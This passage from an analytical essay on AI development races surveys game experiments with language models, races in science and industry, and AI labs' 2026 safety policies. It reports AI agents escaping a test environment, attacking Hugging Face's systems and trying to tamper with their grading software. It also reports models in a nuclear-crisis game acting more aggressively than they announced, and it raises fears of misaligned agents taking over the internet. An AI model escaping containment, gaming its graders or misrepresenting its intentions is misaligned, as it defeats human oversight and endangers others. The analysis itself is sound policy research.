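In Armstrong and colleagues' model, by contrast, a disaster caused by the winner's AI hurts everyone, so a developer can't protect itself by losing. The experiment therefore leaves out a developer's main reason to care how cautious its rivals are.

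The model also predicts far more extreme behaviour than people showed, with almost everyone playing unsafe at 10% and 60% and almost nobody doing so at 90%. To fit the data more closely, the researchers had to make players much less responsive to success and more likely to switch strategy at random. A player is almost certain to copy someone who has earned 50 points more in the original setting, but does so only about 62% of the time in the fitted one. The model shows that copying strategies could survive in such a race, but it is not separate evidence that people use them, because its noise was chosen to match the data.

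### Language models in the same game

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, ran the same race with seven language models in August and compared them with the human players. The paper's title refers to frontier models, but five of the seven were small or fast versions that companies sell cheaply. The other two were Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. The shares of unsafe moves for the five cheaper models were as follows. The figures for people leave out the first round.

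| Player | 10% maximum risk | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

Pham and colleagues use "extreme policies" to mean that each model kept to a narrow way of playing, while people varied. They sorted the first five rounds of every race into eleven common patterns. All eleven occurred among people, but 95% of GPT-5-nano's play fell into three mostly safe ones. A simple classifier given only those five rounds correctly identified Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 97% of the time but people only 33% of the time, because people's play overlapped with that of several models. Guessing would have been right 12.5% of the time.

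Claude Opus 5 almost always made unsafe moves when the maximum risk was low and safe ones when it was high. This policy is extreme, but against a copy of itself it is close to the best one according to the table of expected points. GPT-5.4-nano's average was much closer to the human average, but the model hardly responded to its rival's last move, which was the best predictor of what people would do. A matching average is therefore weak evidence that a model can stand in for human players.

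The models' play also depended heavily on their instructions, which described their company's executive as avoiding or seeking risk. The boldest description raised the share of unsafe moves by 50 to 98 percentage points over the most cautious one, depending on the model. Among people, the most and least cautious groups differed by about 5 points. If developers one day let AI systems make such decisions, a few words in the instructions might matter as much as the pressure of competition.

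It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues checked this in detail only for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that was not among the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17%. When the researchers renamed the two moves P and Q, the story around the game changed the model's choices only if P meant safe. Larger models would probably do better, but a sensible-looking series of moves does not prove that they understand the game.

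The formal models mostly predict that more rivals make a race more dangerous. Pham and colleagues ran 180 races with three, four or five companies, using only GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano. GPT-5-nano made unsafe moves 16% of the time with three companies, 27% with four and 22% with five. For GPT-5.4-nano, the rates were 84%, 87% and 84%. Neither model's rate rose steadily. But adding a company also changed the points for each move and the length of the instructions, so this is a weak test of the prediction.

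In these larger races, GPT-5-nano made unsafe moves 20% of the time when it was leading and 33% when it was last, as the falling-behind account would predict. When its instructions favoured risk, the pattern reversed, and it made unsafe moves 63% of the time when leading and 50% when last. This is probably again because making unsafe moves puts a player in the lead.

These larger races were between copies of one model, so they can't show what happens when systems from different developers meet. Torges worries about that case, and the separately trained agents described earlier did badly in it.

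### Threats between language models

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers in a crisis. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's next move, announced an intention and then privately chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. The thirty options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

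Threats mostly failed. The other side de-escalated after only 25% of the 268 actions at the nuclear level, which ranged from alerts to actual strikes. It did so 18% of the time after the use of battlefield nuclear weapons or anything more severe. When it did de-escalate, it only became less aggressive. In 21 games, no model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, however badly it was losing.

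With the payoffs in Clifton's threat game, a threat that works 25% of the time loses the threatener 0.25 on average, so a rational player wouldn't make it. Payne's models kept making such threats. This may have been rational, because an attack in Payne's game could win territory even if the rival didn't back down. Still, threats do the most harm when, as here, targets are stubborn and threateners persist.

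Payne considers whether the models refused to concede because of their training or because they reasoned that any concession would ruin a leader's reputation. The set-up may also explain it, since each model was playing a leader in a contest that one side would win, and no one would really die if it held out. Payne's tournament had no human players, so it can't show whether people in the same roles would have given in more often. He cites a 2024 study that found language models significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China.

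The announcements tested honesty rather than binding commitment, because a model could always do something else. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2 did what they had announced about three-quarters of the time, and Gemini 3 Flash did so half the time. Claude's actions matched its announcements 84% of the time at low levels of escalation, but in the middle range, 70% of its actions were more aggressive than announced. Its rivals had a record of these mismatches but did not adjust.

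A commitment race needs players who can bind themselves, which the players in Payne's study couldn't do. Survey experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz, which Payne cites, address this more directly. They suggest that nuclear threats may be more believable when an automated system backs them, because people then have less control over whether to carry them out. The Soviet Dead Hand system relied on the same logic. However, a survey measures what people say about such a threat, not how they would respond to one.

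Payne also concludes that credibility on both sides sped up escalation instead of deterring it. His evidence is a game between two copies of Claude that treated each other's announcements as credible. They used nuclear weapons by the fourth turn, and the game ended by the seventh. Two copies of GPT-5.2 treated each other's announcements as equally credible, but their game lasted all 40 turns. One game per pairing is too little evidence to separate the effect of credibility from the tendencies of a particular model.

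GPT-5.2 played very differently when games had a deadline. Against other models, it lost all four games without a deadline and won six of the eight with a deadline. The highest level of escalation it typically reached rose from nuclear posturing to beyond the threat of a strategic strike. This resembles the formal model in which a state that is about to lose the race deploys an unsafe system in desperation. Payne warns that only particular scenarios had deadlines, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the change. Even so, a developer that tested a model only in open-ended situations could misjudge how it behaves when time is short.

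Some scenarios put a rising power against a declining one, the situation in which Powell's argument predicts that bargaining will fail. In every such game, the models reasoned that they should act before the balance shifted. This is poor evidence for Powell's argument, because the models were repeating a premise from the rising power's instructions, which included a warning that its opportunity might not return.

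Accidents caused two of the three all-out nuclear wars. The software sometimes replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one and told only that model. In both wars, GPT-5.2 had already chosen a very high level of escalation, and the accident raised it to all-out war. Gemini deliberately chose all-out war in the third. Claude never did, although it threatened a strategic strike or came close to one in 64% of its games.

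The experiment shows that language models will make threats and act on them in a role-playing exercise without being told to hate the other side, but it can't show how often they would do so with real weapons. A threat against a rival's cities is also much smaller than a threat to create suffering on the scale of an s-risk.

### War games about AI races

In Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about the future of AI, teams playing governments and AI companies decide over several turns what to develop, what to deploy and whom to make deals with. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes what facilitators saw in 43 sessions over four years.

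Races between teams were destabilising, and avoiding a catastrophe usually required countries to cooperate. Governments and companies struggled to align their interests.

The importance of cooperation fits Gan's model, in which a common rule lowers the danger far more than restraint by one developer. But players lose nothing real when their imaginary AI destroys the world, so they may race more readily than real governments and companies would.

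These findings come from the facilitators, who also help decide what happens after each move. If they believe rushed AI is dangerous, rushed AI will tend to cause disasters in the game, and the players will learn to expect them. The sessions can reveal options and misunderstandings that a formal model leaves out, such as a conflict between a government and its own companies, but they are much less useful for estimating how likely a disaster is.

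A long series of games could still test particular claims, such as the prediction from Fudenberg and Koh's model that agreements last longer when rivals discover violations quickly. Organisers might run half the sessions with reliable inspections and half without, assign teams at random, and count how many agreements survive in each half. The 43 sessions did not include a randomised comparison of this kind.

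*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three more recent exercises with senior officials, held in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, fifteen to twenty officials played cabinet members responding to large-scale cyberattacks by criminals using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model with government backing. These participants were closer to real decision-makers than Prolific recruits are. But they were managing a crisis together, with no rival developer to outpace, so the exercises provide little evidence of whether such officials would give up safety to stay ahead.

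## Evidence from races in science and other industries

Real competitors have more at stake than volunteers in an experiment, and in a few fields outsiders can measure the quality of the competitors' work. The most detailed study of this kind is about biologists who race to publish the shapes of proteins.

### Rushed work on important proteins

Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, and the first team to publish a protein's structure gets most of the credit. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) used the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of these structures, to test whether the race for credit lowers their quality.

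The archive scores every structure the same way, however important the protein is. Hill and Stein combined three of its measures: how detailed the X-ray data is, how well the finished model predicts data the researchers set aside, and how many parts of the protein bend at unlikely angles. The archive calculates or checks these scores itself, so researchers can't inflate them.

Competition was harder to measure. Hill and Stein counted a race when a second team had already submitted a structure of the same protein by the time the archive released the first team's, which happened for about 8% of structures. But researchers hurry because they fear a rival, even if none turns up. So Hill and Stein also predicted how often other scientists would cite each structure, using only facts known in advance, such as the species and the number of earlier papers on the protein. They called this prediction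 the structure's potential.

Proteins at the 90th percentile of potential were about 60% more likely to end up in a race than those at the 10th. Researchers finished the high-potential structures more than two months sooner, but those structures were 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality. A drop of that size would move an average structure to roughly the bottom quarter.

Adjusting for protein size, which strongly predicts quality, reduced the gap by only a tenth. This suggests that the gap isn't mainly due to important proteins being harder to work on. When Hill and Stein compared projects led by the same scientist, the gap was still about 0.5 standard deviations.

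Their best test used publicly funded groups whose job is to map as many proteins as possible. These groups publish papers on only 19% of their structures, compared with 83% for other researchers, so they have less reason to race. The quality of their structures also fell as potential rose, but only by about 0.3 standard deviations. If difficulty explains that much of the drop among other researchers, racing accounts for the remaining 0.4. This calculation assumes that potential and hidden difficulty are related in the same way for both kinds of researcher, although the public groups tend to choose smaller and less studied proteins.

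Structures that had been in a race scored almost the same as the rest, which does not fit this explanation well. Hill and Stein reply that recorded races are a poor guide to how much competition researchers expected. That is plausible, but it means the evidence comes from projects that were likely to attract rivals rather than projects known to have had them.

A survey experiment avoids this problem. Hill and Stein asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project and randomly told them that another team was either very unlikely or very likely to be working on it. Those told that a rival was very likely planned to spend 11 months on the project, compared with 17 for the others, and scored only 3.4% lower on an index of the checks they would make before submitting. Researchers in most of the other fields surveyed gave similar answers. However, fewer than one in ten of the people contacted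 replied, and they might act differently in a real project.

### What the rush cost, and how biologists once avoided it

Later teams eventually made up about three-quarters of the lost quality, but they usually had to start again with new crystals, and the first improvement took 3.1 years on average. Hill and Stein estimate that repeated work since 1971 has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion in total. They reach the highest figure by attributing every repeated structure to racing, and even the lowest probably includes some work that better equipment would have prompted anyway. They do not conclude that science needs less competition, since competition also encourages effort and early publication.

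The reward for winning these races is fairly modest. According to Kellogg Insight (2025), a business school magazine, *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025) found that the runner-up's paper gets 21% fewer citations and is nearly 20% less likely to appear in a top journal. People can therefore rush even when a contest isn't winner-takes-all.

Structural biologists once had an informal custom for preventing races without a regulator. When a team announced that it had grown crystals of a protein, other teams would leave that protein alone. The custom broke down as more researchers entered the field and fewer unsolved proteins remained, and biologists now keep their projects secret.

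### Garages that pass polluting cars

In New York State, private garages test cars' emissions for a fee that the state sets. Garages can't compete on price, but they can attract drivers by passing their cars. Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) studied 28 million tests from 2007 to 2010 in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*. Drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same garage the next year.

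Each additional garage within 0.2 miles was associated with a rise of 0.07 to 0.09 percentage points in the share of cars that passed. Only 7% of cars fail, so this rise equals about one in every hundred cars that would otherwise have failed.

The best evidence of cheating comes from comparing older and newer cars. A mechanic can hide a fault by clearing the car's computer, but this also resets several indicators, which take many miles of driving to set again. Inspectors could accept two unset indicators on cars from 2000 or earlier but only one on newer cars, so older cars were easier to pass dishonestly. Each extra rival raised the pass rate of older cars by about 0.25 percentage points and had almost no effect on newer ones, which is hard to explain if the testing was honest.

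Bennett and colleagues also looked at stations that test only their owners' fleets and so have no customers to lose. Pass rates there fell by about 0.8 percentage points for each additional garage nearby. Fleet cars in areas with many garages probably differ in some other way, so these stations are an imperfect comparison.

In their first year, new garages' pass rates rose about four times as steeply with the number of rivals as those of established garages. About three-quarters of new garages stopped testing within two years, so they badly needed customers. The state revoked 66 licences and suspended 109 in 2010, but this enforcement did not remove the effect of competition.

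Large manufacturers have cheated on emissions too. Volkswagen fitted cars with devices that could detect when a test was under way and change how the car ran. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes research that linked fiercer competition among carmakers to more cheating.

In the garage study, competition gave customers what they wanted at the expense of everyone's air quality. AI companies may face similar pressure if customers prefer a model that refuses fewer dangerous requests. Competition would instead push companies to reduce faults that harm the customer, such as an AI agent deleting a company's files.

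### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both cases, a faulty sensor triggered flight-control software that repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down. The plane had two of these sensors, but the software relied on only one.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure blamed the 737 MAX crashes on mistaken technical assumptions, a lack of openness by Boeing's managers and very weak oversight by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). In its summary, the committee also pointed to "tremendous financial pressure" to compete with Airbus's new A320neo. Axios reported in *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX crashes* (2020) that this pressure led to extensive efforts to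 cut costs and stay on schedule. FAA managers also overruled their own experts at Boeing's request.

The inquiry drew on about 600,000 pages of records and two dozen official interviews, so it gives a detailed account of events, but it is weaker evidence that competition caused them. The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, and they studied this aircraft because it had crashed. Airbus faced the same rivalry without a comparable disaster. Organisations can also rush without a competitor. The board that investigated the 2003 loss of the space shuttle Columbia found that schedule pressure had affected decisions at NASA, which was not racing anyone.

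Boeing and the FAA have suggested that the plane's certification complied with the regulations. If so, the rules were inadequate, because a company under pressure could meet them without building a safe plane.

### Industries where rivals stayed safe

Air travel has become much safer despite fierce competition. In 1978, Congress began removing controls on American airlines' fares and routes, and new carriers undercut the old ones. But the FAA still set safety rules for all of them, and the fatal accident rate continued to fall over the following decades.

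Competition can improve safety when customers can see how safe a product is. The US government began publishing crash-test results for new cars in the late 1970s, and carmakers now advertise good ratings.

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who worked at OpenAI, asked why drug companies don't race to the bottom on safety, even though they also gain by being early. They thought the most likely reason was that companies in established industries have to bear more of the harm from their own failures. Regulators can keep a drug off the market, injured patients can sue, and a bad reputation drives customers away. Drug companies can still compete on speed, but only if they meet a minimum level of safety.

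Time pressure can cause mistakes even in vaccine trials. Hill and Stein mention AstraZeneca's trial of its COVID-19 vaccine, in which some volunteers accidentally received half doses, probably because of the rush. Scientists said the error made them less confident in the results. But the error came to light during a trial, and catching errors before a vaccine is approved is one reason regulators require trials.

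Askell and colleagues expected these protections to be weaker for AI. Buyers can't easily judge whether a complex model is safe, and regulators and the company itself may struggle too. Much of the harm may fall on people who never bought the product. AI companies can move to another country, and the technology may change faster than the law.

Liability also fails when the possible harm is greater than the company's wealth. Suppose skipping a safety test saves a company 10 but adds a 5% chance of an accident that causes 500 in harm. The expected harm is 25, so a company that had to pay for all of it would run the test. But a company worth only 100 can lose at most 100, so its expected loss is 5, and it gains by skipping the test even if the courts work perfectly.

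Companies may also restrain each other when an accident at one would hurt them all. After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, American nuclear utilities set up an institute to inspect one another's plants. Askell and colleagues list shared losses as one of five conditions that help rivals cooperate, along with trust, shared gains, little to lose if others cheat and little to gain by cheating. Unlike AI companies, most of the utilities had regional monopolies, so they could spend more on safety without losing customers to each other.

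These examples show that competition need not lower safety, but Askell and colleagues did not measure how much each protection contributes. They also note that later entrants sometimes do better than pioneers by copying them and avoiding their mistakes. If that happens in AI, developers have less reason to hurry.

### Two lessons from the nuclear arms race

The United States began its atomic bomb project largely because it feared that Germany would build a bomb first. In late 1944, Allied investigators in Europe learned that Germany was far from having one. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project, but nearly all his colleagues stayed, and they tested a bomb two months after Germany surrendered. Similarly, the United States learned in 1961 that the Soviet Union had few missiles, but still went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

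Fear of a rival can therefore start a programme that carries on after the evidence for the fear has gone. But there were also other reasons to continue. The United States was still at war with Japan in 1945, and the Soviet Union built a huge missile force later in the 1960s. By then, the armed forces and their suppliers also had an interest in keeping the programmes going. Better information about a rival might prevent a race more easily than it could stop one.

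The nuclear arms race also suggests that agreements last when each side can check that the other is complying. In 1963, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where other countries could detect them from a distance. Underground tests were harder to detect because they could be mistaken for earthquakes, so the Americans wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet territory. The Soviet government would accept no more than three, so the treaty left underground tests out. Both superpowers carried out more tests after the treaty than before it, nearly all of them underground.

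The first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) ended in 1972 with a freeze on the number of launchers for long-range missiles. Satellite images showed how many missile silos and submarines each side had, but not how many warheads each missile carried. The agreement did not limit warheads, and both sides put several on a single missile, so their arsenals kept growing.

These cases fit the theory that rivals will not trust a limit they cannot check. So does the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, which had no inspections and which the Soviet Union violated by secretly expanding its programme after signing. But governments may also have chosen limits that they didn't much mind accepting. Their ability to check a limit also depends partly on how much inspection they are willing to allow. In 1987, the two superpowers agreed to let inspectors into each other's missile bases, which had seemed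 out of the question in 1963. A speed limit on AI would need a similar change in willingness, because much of what inspectors would have to check happens inside companies.

### Which conditions carry over to AI

| Condition | In the earlier races | In AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | Biologists hide which proteins they are studying | Carries over: companies keep their strongest models private |
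| A large first prize | Runners-up in biology lose about a fifth of their citations | Carries over, and many developers expect a much larger prize |
| Shared harm | Polluting cars harm everyone nearby | Carries over, and a disaster could harm the whole world |
| Later repair | Other teams redo poor protein structures | May not carry over, since some disasters would be permanent |
| An agreed measure of quality | The archive scores every protein structure | Does not carry over: no accepted score shows that an advanced AI system is safe |
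| Limits that outsiders can check | Satellites can count missile silos | Carries over to data centres, but not to the research inside them |

AI development shares most of the conditions that encourage rushing in these fields, but lacks most of those that limited the damage. This makes it more likely that AI developers will cut corners under pressure, but we can't estimate how much they will cut from the size of the effect in biology or emissions testing. None of these studies tests whether rushed work could lead to an s-risk.

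A garage owner who passes a dirty car suffers almost none of the harm from its pollution, whereas the head of an AI company could die in a disaster that the company caused. AI developers therefore also have a reason to be careful that the garages lacked, provided they believe the danger is real and that slowing down would reduce it.

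## What AI developers have done under competition

In February 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, withdrew a promise to stop developing AI if its safety measures fell too far behind. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". Developers rarely give such direct evidence that competition affects their safety policies.

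### Safety policies that depend on rivals

In its first policy on catastrophic risks, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, which it can't promise to follow alone. Anthropic argues that if a careful developer paused while careless ones carried on, the careless ones would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The company admitted that this had not happened yet, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

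The July 2026 version of the policy still includes some promises about "highly capable" models. These are roughly models that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or that double the pace of AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and no rival is close | To delay until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained, or until its lead is gone |
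| Every rival with such a model can show that the risk is contained | To match or exceed their precautions, delaying if necessary |
| A rival adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| The race is close and at least one rival is careless | Nothing specific, though it would "strongly consider" pausing |

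Most formal models of a race describe the last situation, which is where the policy binds Anthropic least. The promise for a company in the lead also applies only briefly, because the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. The promise to match careful rivals requires strong evidence about all of them, which is hard to get while companies keep their best models private.

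Holding back only if others do is a sensible strategy in a Stag Hunt. Whether Anthropic lost anything valuable by adopting this strategy depends on how much a developer can achieve by holding back alone. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that is level with a racing rival gains no safety by slowing down. In Gan's model, a developer that limits itself alone achieves about a quarter of what a common rule would, so Anthropic's old promise would have had some value.

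People disagree about how firm that promise was. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay that defends the change, points out that earlier versions allowed Anthropic to drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. A critic who replied to the essay had understood the policy as unconditional and had never heard Anthropic's staff describe it otherwise. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reported that some outsiders had stopped trusting any developer's safety commitments. If rivals reacted the same way, Anthropic would find it harder to make a believable promise in later negotiations.

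Two competitors had already made their policies conditional on what other developers do. In April 2025, OpenAI added to its Preparedness Framework that it might relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind said that its adoption of some measures may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones.

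When several companies have clauses like these, the least careful developer can affect everyone's standards. Suppose three companies score 80 out of 100 for safety, and two of them are willing to drop to 5 points above the least careful company. If the third falls to 50, the others may fall to 55. The same clauses could make a legal minimum more effective, since a law that kept the third company at 80 would leave the others no grounds under their clauses for lowering their standards.

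### Testing, releases and resignations

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut the time for testing new models from months to days. Testers had six months with GPT-4 before its release in 2023. People familiar with the testing blamed competitive pressure, while OpenAI said it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them.

In October 2024, Anthropic lengthened the interval between its full evaluations from three months to six, because the shorter interval had forced its teams to put frequent tests ahead of thorough ones. Less frequent testing isn't always worse, so outsiders can't reliably judge whether a developer's testing has declined just by counting tests.

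OpenAI's conduct in 2026 is better evidence of neglected warnings. In July, about 1,200 of its AI agents escaped from a test environment. According to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, hundreds of them attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and tried to tamper with the software grading them. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) recounts a September New York Times report that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before its AI systems started breaking into other organisations' computers.

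After the escape, OpenAI paused one kind of training, slowed its other development, and stopped work on its next model, Astra. A developer can therefore slow down while competing, at least after a serious scare. The slowdown was short, and by November OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra and a successor. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Fast releases give outsiders less time to study each model, but they don't prove that a company tests carelessly, because it can test several models at once.

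Some researchers have resigned in protest. Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling advanced AI, left in May 2024, saying that the company had put products ahead of safety. Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher, left Anthropic in early 2026, and City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI* cites reports that the company's change to its safety policy was part of the reason.

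The most prominent resignation was that of Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic on 9 September 2026 after three years training models there and at OpenAI. In posts that drew more than 125 million views, he accused both companies of racing to build AI that improves itself and of "gambling with our lives". But Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that he also told Axios he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat competitors. He worried that it might do so as the pressure grew. His testimony is therefore stronger evidence of fear inside the companies than of Anthropic having already compromised safety.

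Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). The admission carries some weight because Hubinger still worked there and had little to gain from it.

In October 2026, METR, an outside group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, published a review of Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment. METR's best guess was that the claim was true, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause one, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It called Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. If METR is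 right, the margin of safety will shrink as models improve unless Anthropic's methods improve too, and competition leaves less time to improve them.

None of this shows how the same companies would have behaved without rivals. OpenAI's executives might have ignored warnings because they feared Google, wanted to please investors, or found the warnings unconvincing. Leaks and resignations are also a biased sample, since contented employees have less reason to talk to journalists. Internal records from before and after a rival caught up would be better evidence. The congressional inquiry into Boeing had such records, but nobody has published a comparable set for an AI company.

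### Whether one company can start a race to the top

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that competition can also improve safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes a "race to the top", in which a careful company succeeds commercially and its rivals copy its precautions to attract staff and customers. When people accept a job at Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He writes that after a few people do this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

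Some history fits this account. Anthropic published its safety policy in September 2023, OpenAI followed in December, and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Leike joined Anthropic shortly after leaving OpenAI. But governments were also pressing for such policies. Britain asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023, and sixteen companies promised at the next summit to produce frameworks like Anthropic's. It is hard to tell how much Anthropic's example influenced other developers and how much the summits did.

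The history of clauses about rivals suggests that companies can copy weaker commitments too. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both had such clauses in 2025, a year before Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. Anthropic may not have been copying them, but by its own reasoning it would very likely have fallen behind if it had been the only company to bind itself.

Amodei's method probably works best for precautions that take little time. Suppose publishing a risk report costs a company $1 million and attracts talent worth $3 million, while a six-month delay costs $40 million and attracts the same talent. Rivals would copy the report but not the delay. Anthropic's promise to match better safeguards applies only where the cost is similar, and doesn't necessarily extend to delays.

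Amodei acknowledges that taking the lead gives a company more influence over its rivals but also speeds up the whole field. He believes that Anthropic's record justifies the strategy overall. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards its own safety standards. He thinks this is a poor exchange because he considers those standards badly inadequate. He also notes that even Amodei believes a company can lead by example from second place.

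Settling the question would require comparing the present with a world in which Anthropic had never existed or had stayed slightly behind its rivals. Amodei's recruiting story is plausible evidence that rivals copy some practices, but he heads the company that benefits, and candidates may name whatever practice they think Anthropic wants to hear about.

### The leaders ask to slow down

On 12 September 2026, three days after Coxon resigned, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, a proposal to slow the whole industry. He gave two reasons for acting now. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. The second was that the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a misaligned group of agents would do. He feared that such a group could take over the internet within 6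 to 12 months.

His plan has three steps, which need not happen in order:

1. Each leading developer gives outside evaluators lasting access to its work, much like an employee's.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments.
3. Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as compliance can be verified.

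Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Amodei asked for pacing rather than a halt, and he thought earlier calls for a pause were premature because the models of 2023 were too weak for researchers to learn much about alignment from them.

Within nine hours, the heads of three competitors had supported Dario Amodei. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" and that OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed on the need to pace the frontier. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct but said the details needed work. More than 1,300 employees of American AI companies had also signed an open letter on pacing, according to *Should we pace AI self improvement* (Fist and Khan). The letter asked the government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing, a more modest request than a slowdown.

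The leaders' statements were not commitments. In the Stag Hunt described earlier, a developer gains by persuading its rival to hold back, whether it intends to race or to hold back itself, so both kinds of developer would have reason to post the same message. David Sacks, a former Trump official, made a similar point when he dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He wrote that if they didn't, people would know the proposal was a bid for regulatory capture or an election-season trick.

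Public statements may still have some effect. Employees and politicians can quote them later, and each company now knows that the others have at least considered slowing down. But a rival would learn more from an action that put the company at a disadvantage, such as a delay the rival could verify.

### An accord without a speed limit

President Trump did not adopt the slowdown. On 29 September, he vowed not to "stifle" AI and signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six technology executives, from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists others who attended the meeting but did not sign, including the heads of Microsoft and the chipmaker AMD.

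Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes the one-page text, which sets out "four layers of controls and audits". Each company promised to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, have an internal team check that monitoring, hire an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee the work. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards.

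*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", but it sets no penalties and nobody can enforce it in court. Gan expects it not to slow the race because it doesn't limit how fast anyone may develop AI. Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start", and Sacks praised the companies for accepting responsibility.

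The auditing could still help if the auditors are independent and strict. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor or testing method. Each company can therefore choose its own auditor, who may be tempted to be lenient to keep its business, like the New York garages that passed polluting cars. A government could reduce that temptation by assigning auditors to companies or by paying the auditors from a common fund.

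The accord did spread one of Amodei's ideas. Seventeen days after Anthropic promised to admit outside evaluators, five more companies had promised to hire some kind of outside auditor or evaluator. This is a point in favour of the race to the top, although the companies' recent accidents gave them other reasons to sign. The accord also does not require companies to give evaluators access like an employee's.

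### Why the companies could not simply agree

The theory of bargaining failure helps explain why four leaders who publicly favoured a slower pace didn't agree to one. Private information, weak commitments and outsiders were all obstacles, and Amodei's plan partly addresses each.

Placing evaluators inside AI companies is one way to find out what developers keep private. A finished model reveals little about what a developer is training next, so Amodei wants evaluators to see training methods as well as models. He compares them to the government supervisors who work inside large banks. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* reports that six METR researchers have had such access at Anthropic since mid-October. Fudenberg and Koh proposed a similar arrangement to expose secret racing.

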